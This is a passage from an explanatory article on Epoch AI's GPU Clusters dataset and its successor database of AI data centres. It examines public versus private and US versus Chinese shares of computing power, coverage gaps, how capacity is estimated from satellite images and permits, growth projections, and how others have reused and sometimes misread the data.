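(40 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (40 ÷ 0.15 + 60 ÷ 0.5) = 69%

The same correction raises companies' share in 2025 from 80% to 93%. Their share would have grown by 24 percentage points instead of 40, and they would already have owned most of the world's capacity in 2019. The assumed coverage of public systems is only an illustration, but it shows that the data support private dominance in 2025 more firmly than public dominance in 2019.

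Comparing the largest systems avoids some of this difficulty, because governments rarely hide their biggest civilian supercomputers. The leading private systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public system in March 2025 and had 22% of Colossus's performance. Any larger private system that the team missed would widen that gap.

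Evidence that does not depend on finding clusters also supports the finding that the private sector dominates. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It based its ownership estimates on chip sales, company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of the largest data centres.

### The American and Chinese shares

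In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. These shares are based on where the hardware is, but companies elsewhere can rent much of it through cloud services. China's recorded share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell. The authors say they don't know whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

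The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The paper gives these totals:

| | 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| US ÷ China | 4.8 | 7.7 |

In the paper's text, the American total is "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither ratio. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the largest ratio it allows is 855,000 divided by 105,000, or about 8.1.

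The gap between 4.8 and 7.7 arises because the paper's H100-equivalents here use the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the count for systems with no faster 8-bit mode. Several Chinese records in Epoch AI's table list the same figure for 16-bit speed and highest speed. Some of those systems may have chips that are no faster at 8 bits, but for others the owner may have announced only one speed, in which case H100-equivalents would understate China's total. The 16-bit ratio of 4.8 avoids this problem and is consistent with the shares of 75% and 15%.

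Epoch AI believes that the dataset's overall distribution is "broadly representative" despite the low coverage, mainly because coverage seems to be similar in the two largest countries, at about 15% for major American companies and 10–20% for China. If the team missed the same proportion in both countries, their relative sizes in the dataset would still be right. The team avoided drawing conclusions about individual companies or types of chip, where it knew coverage was uneven.

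The 15% figure, however, comes from the test of eight companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, and covers their chips wherever they are. It is therefore not really a measurement for the United States. The same figures give 17–21% for the six American companies alone. Epoch AI did not check coverage in any other country and warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more.

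Modest differences in coverage could have an effect of about that size. Epoch AI's chart puts China at 14.1%. If the dataset covered 20% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, China's true share would be 11%. If it covered only 10% of Chinese capacity, and still 15% of everyone else's, China's true share would be 20%. The United States would be far ahead in both cases.

A single entry can also noticeably change the national shares. Colossus has a 16-bit performance of 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, slightly more than all the recorded Chinese systems combined. If xAI had kept it secret, the recorded American share would have been about 70% and the Chinese share about 19%.

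The largest known gaps affect the totals for both China and the United States. At a seventh of an H100 each, the million H20s missing from the analysis would amount to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than the dataset's total for China. The 4 million missing TPUs are a bigger gap. Even at a quarter of an H100 each, they would equal a million H100s, more than the dataset's American total, and many of them are presumably in the United States. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs.

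The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, made a very different estimate. It gave China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which compares the two economies. The academy may have counted more kinds of equipment than Epoch, which looked only for large clusters. Still, Epoch's data would fit with a Chinese lead of that size only if the team had missed a far larger proportion of Chinese systems than American ones, and the comparison with IDC shows no sign of that.

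*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives an estimate much closer to Epoch's. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. About 1 million of those are in other countries, so counting by location, as Epoch's dataset does, would leave China with about 9%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its world total and many of its chip counts from Epoch's later research on chip sales.

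## Later updates, the replacement database and uses by others

Pilz and colleagues published their paper in April 2025 and promised to release the dataset soon afterwards. Epoch AI announced the paper and the dataset in its June newsletter. The dataset's web page was still called AI Supercomputers when Pilz and colleagues updated it on 23 July. It was called GPU Clusters in the copy Epoch AI last updated on 6 September, so the name probably changed between those dates.

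Epoch chose the new name because of the dataset's broad coverage. It explained on the renamed page that many GPU clusters do work unrelated to AI, even if their chips could run AI models. The dataset's totals therefore measure capacity that could serve AI, including some used for other purposes.

Epoch AI later added a notice that the dataset is deprecated, without giving a date or reason. An early version of the notice directs readers to the Frontier Data Centers database, which opened on 4 November 2025, so the notice can't be older than that. *AI data centers*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on the subject, lists 13 March 2026 as the last update to GPU Clusters.

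The data remain free to download and reuse with credit. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) still described the file as "refreshed daily". The last listed update was in March, so the phrase probably means that the website regenerates the file each day, not that anyone is still adding clusters.

### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI offers a raw file and a processed one. It recommends the processed file, which leaves out rumours, possible duplicates and clusters that may not be in one place. Totals differ depending on the file and its date. For example, *Compute Power by Geography*, an online map of the dataset by Visuals for Humans, gives a total of 786 clusters and shows 482 of them.

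| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 825 | All entries when the paper came out |
| 786 | All entries in the copy used for the online map |
| 726 | The 825 entries without the 99 marked "Exclude" |
| 501, or "over 500" | Those of the 726 that date from 2019 to 2025 |
| 482 | Entries in a later copy that meet the conditions for the paper's main analysis |
| 470 | Entries that met the same conditions when the paper came out |

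The number of entries fell from 825 to 786, presumably because Epoch removed or merged some. The map's makers describe the 482 as clusters with confirmed locations and performance data, but Epoch did not select them on that basis. According to Epoch's guide to the fields, only 466 of the 482 have a country listed and only 442 have a 16-bit speed.

### The AI data centers database

Epoch AI launched the replacement database as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the hub covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the chips that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch later renamed it the AI data centers database and added sites in other countries.

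Epoch AI estimates that its coverage rose to 26% in March 2026 and to 44% in September, when it included 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Epoch AI's newest list has 99 sites. Fewer than 100 sites can cover a larger share of the world's capacity than 500 clusters did in 2025 because the biggest sites now hold the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s.

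Epoch finds sites through news reports, social media, other databases, its own list of GPU clusters and satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While studying a Meta site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

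In these images, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show when land was cleared and construction began. To count the fans on each cooling unit, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits add details that images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so American sites normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest sites increasingly have backup capacity well below peak demand, so Epoch checks the capacity figures against other evidence.

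The next step is to estimate power from cooling, since nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the capacity the computing equipment needs. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole site's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

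At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Finally, Epoch estimates the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For chips from companies other than NVIDIA, the two overheads combine to a factor of 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would therefore have about 57,000 chips. When the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

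This reverses the method used for the older dataset, where the team mostly started with a chip count and calculated power from it. In the newer database, the power figure is usually better supported than the chip count, which depends on an assumption about what is inside the building.

### How accurate the new estimates are

The Stargate site in Abilene was already in GPU Clusters as a planned system. For the newer database, Epoch made six estimates of the total power of each building, some based on reported capacities and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest. That is close agreement for such different methods, though several of the estimates may depend on statements by the same companies.

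The newer database also tracks Abilene's growth. Epoch estimates Abilene's capacity at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. The latest figure is just over a million.

Across all sites, Epoch expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Abilene, which Epoch estimates at 824 megawatts, the range is about 590 to 1,150. In the two cases where Epoch learned a site's actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch had used those reference figures to adjust the model, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with new sites.

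Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the cooling model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The researchers saw that this was unrealistic and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch can't use the model on them.

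*Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

The published data can also contain mistakes. The table Epoch AI released with its June 2026 analysis has an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so adding up the whole table would count Omaha twice.

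### What the older dataset still offers

| | GPU Clusters | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 2019 to early 2025 | 2024 onwards |
| Unit | Chips on one continuous campus | Nearby buildings, usually within 10 km, with a shared owner or operator |
| Main evidence | Announcements, news reports and existing lists | Satellite images, permits and company documents |
| Smallest systems | About 1,000 H100s since 2025 | Roughly 100 MW when complete, less outside the US |
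| Cost | Computing hardware | Hardware, buildings, land and construction |
| Chinese systems | Anonymous, with rounded figures | Named |

The newer database has better coverage of owners that publish little. The older dataset included under 4% of Google's TPUs, whereas Epoch's June 2026 table has 16 sites with Google's name. One of them, in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest AI data centre Epoch knew of in August 2024. Satellite images also let Epoch publish estimates for named Chinese sites. It estimates Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

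But the newer database can't be used to measure how AI computing grew from 2019 to 2023, when governments owned many of the leading machines. It also leaves out most smaller systems. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run nearly 80,000 H100s, based on the older documentation's allowance for servers. Frontier, at 40 megawatts, would be both too small and too early to be included.

Joining the two series is risky for the same reasons. Both list Colossus at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, but both figures ultimately depend on what the company disclosed. For other sites, a jump between the series could come from the wider definition of a site or from better detection.

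### The paper's projections and later estimates

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends they found continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Colossus would come close to these figures after five years of growth at the paper's rates. One year of the same growth gives a June 2026 benchmark of about 510,000 H100-equivalents, 610 megawatts and $13 billion.

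Comparing the paper's figures with Epoch's newer estimates requires some adjustments. The paper's power figures include cooling, whereas Epoch now ranks sites by IT power alone. Its cost figures cover only hardware, which makes up about two-thirds of the capital cost in the newer database. Its growth figures use 16-bit precision and Epoch now uses 8-bit, although this makes little difference for chips that, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits. No adjustment can correct for the difference in unit, because the buildings of a data centre may not work together as one system.

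Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. That matches the size Epoch's timeline gives for the site from late March to June 2026. The 1.1 gigawatts probably includes cooling, judging by later figures for the site.

| | One year of the paper's growth | New Carlisle, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 510,000 | 700,000 |
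| Power, including cooling | 610 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Hardware cost | $13 billion | About $24 billion |

New Carlisle was well ahead of the paper's trend on all three measures. It was furthest ahead on power and cost, partly because its chips need more electricity for the same theoretical speed. In Epoch's latest figures, it has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio took the record for computing capacity on 28 May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

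The records have also risen faster than the paper's trends. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every 7 months and the record for IT power every 10 months. The paper's doubling times for the top ten systems were 9 months for performance and about a year for power.

It is less clear that growth has really sped up. The newer trend for computing capacity is based on about ten records, which only five sites set in less than two years. When Epoch repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, 90% of the results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the paper's 2.5-fold rate.

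Epoch AI's list of planned sites, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), gives some idea of how realistic 9 gigawatts is. The largest planned site is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. With cooling, that is about 2.7 gigawatts, slightly above the 2.3 gigawatts implied by the paper's growth rate for June 2028. The hardware would cost about $59 billion at Epoch's standard rate, compared with about $50 billion on the paper's trend.

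Fairwater would therefore keep the record near the paper's projected path, but the record would still have to more than triple in the following two years to reach 9 gigawatts. Epoch's list includes no site that large, but this is weak evidence that none will be built in time, because Epoch only includes projects already under construction and so can rarely look more than two or three years ahead. Delays are common, however. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027, and it now expects completion at least six months later than that.

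Pilz and colleagues thought power would be the main obstacle. They pointed out that 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They suggested companies might instead spread a training run over several sites, which would make the size of the largest site a poor guide to the computing power available for one model.

### How others have used the dataset

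The KIRA Center, a German policy organisation, used the dataset in a study comparing Germany's computing capacity with that of other countries. In Epoch AI's annual review (2026), the centre's Philip Fox said that the study "relied heavily" on the dataset and informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

The data may be too imprecise for this use. The United States and China have about 90% of the recorded performance, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ from the recorded one by five percentage points, which may be more than Germany's entire recorded share. The dataset is safer to use for individual German systems, because their records can be checked against their sources.

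The online map from Visuals for Humans uses the dataset's location and 16-bit performance fields. Its makers write that they mapped "every major GPU cluster" and that the United States has 77.6% of global performance. The data doesn't support either statement, because it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The 77.6% is the US share of the performance of the clusters on the map.

Epoch's own wording has sometimes encouraged this reading. Epoch wrote in its newsletter that companies owned 80% of computing power "in our dataset", but on the dataset's page in July 2025 it gave the same figure as the private sector's share of "global AI computing capacity". The paper's abstract limits the American share of 75% to the dataset, but a heading in the paper's summary gives it as a share of all AI supercomputers. HumanProgress, a website about improvements in human well-being, republished the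 newsletter's ownership figure with the qualification intact.

Other websites reuse individual records. *Power & grid demand*, a page on a commercial data-centre website, lists clusters with their owners, chips, H100-equivalents, power and countries, alongside live figures for American electricity demand. The dataset's power figures give peak capacity, so they are not comparable with the live demand figures.

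*Data Center Data Sources*, the source list for a public tracker of data centres and their government approvals, names both of Epoch's databases as a starting point for locations, operators and capacity. The tracker also draws on permits and official registers. Combining the two databases requires care because Abilene and Colossus appear in both.

Planned systems can seriously distort country rankings. Epoch AI's table includes a campus planned for 2031 at Neom, in Saudi Arabia, with an estimated 16-bit speed of 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than five times the total for all the American systems in the paper's analysis. Including it in a ranking could put Saudi Arabia far above countries with large working clusters because of one rough estimate.

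*Epoch AI*, a short news article from Tech Jacks Solutions, attaches the coverage warning to the wrong figure. It reports that global AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and adds that this figure covers only 10–20% of the total. That percentage is Epoch's estimate of the share of global capacity that GPU Clusters included in March 2025, and it does not apply to a worldwide growth rate.
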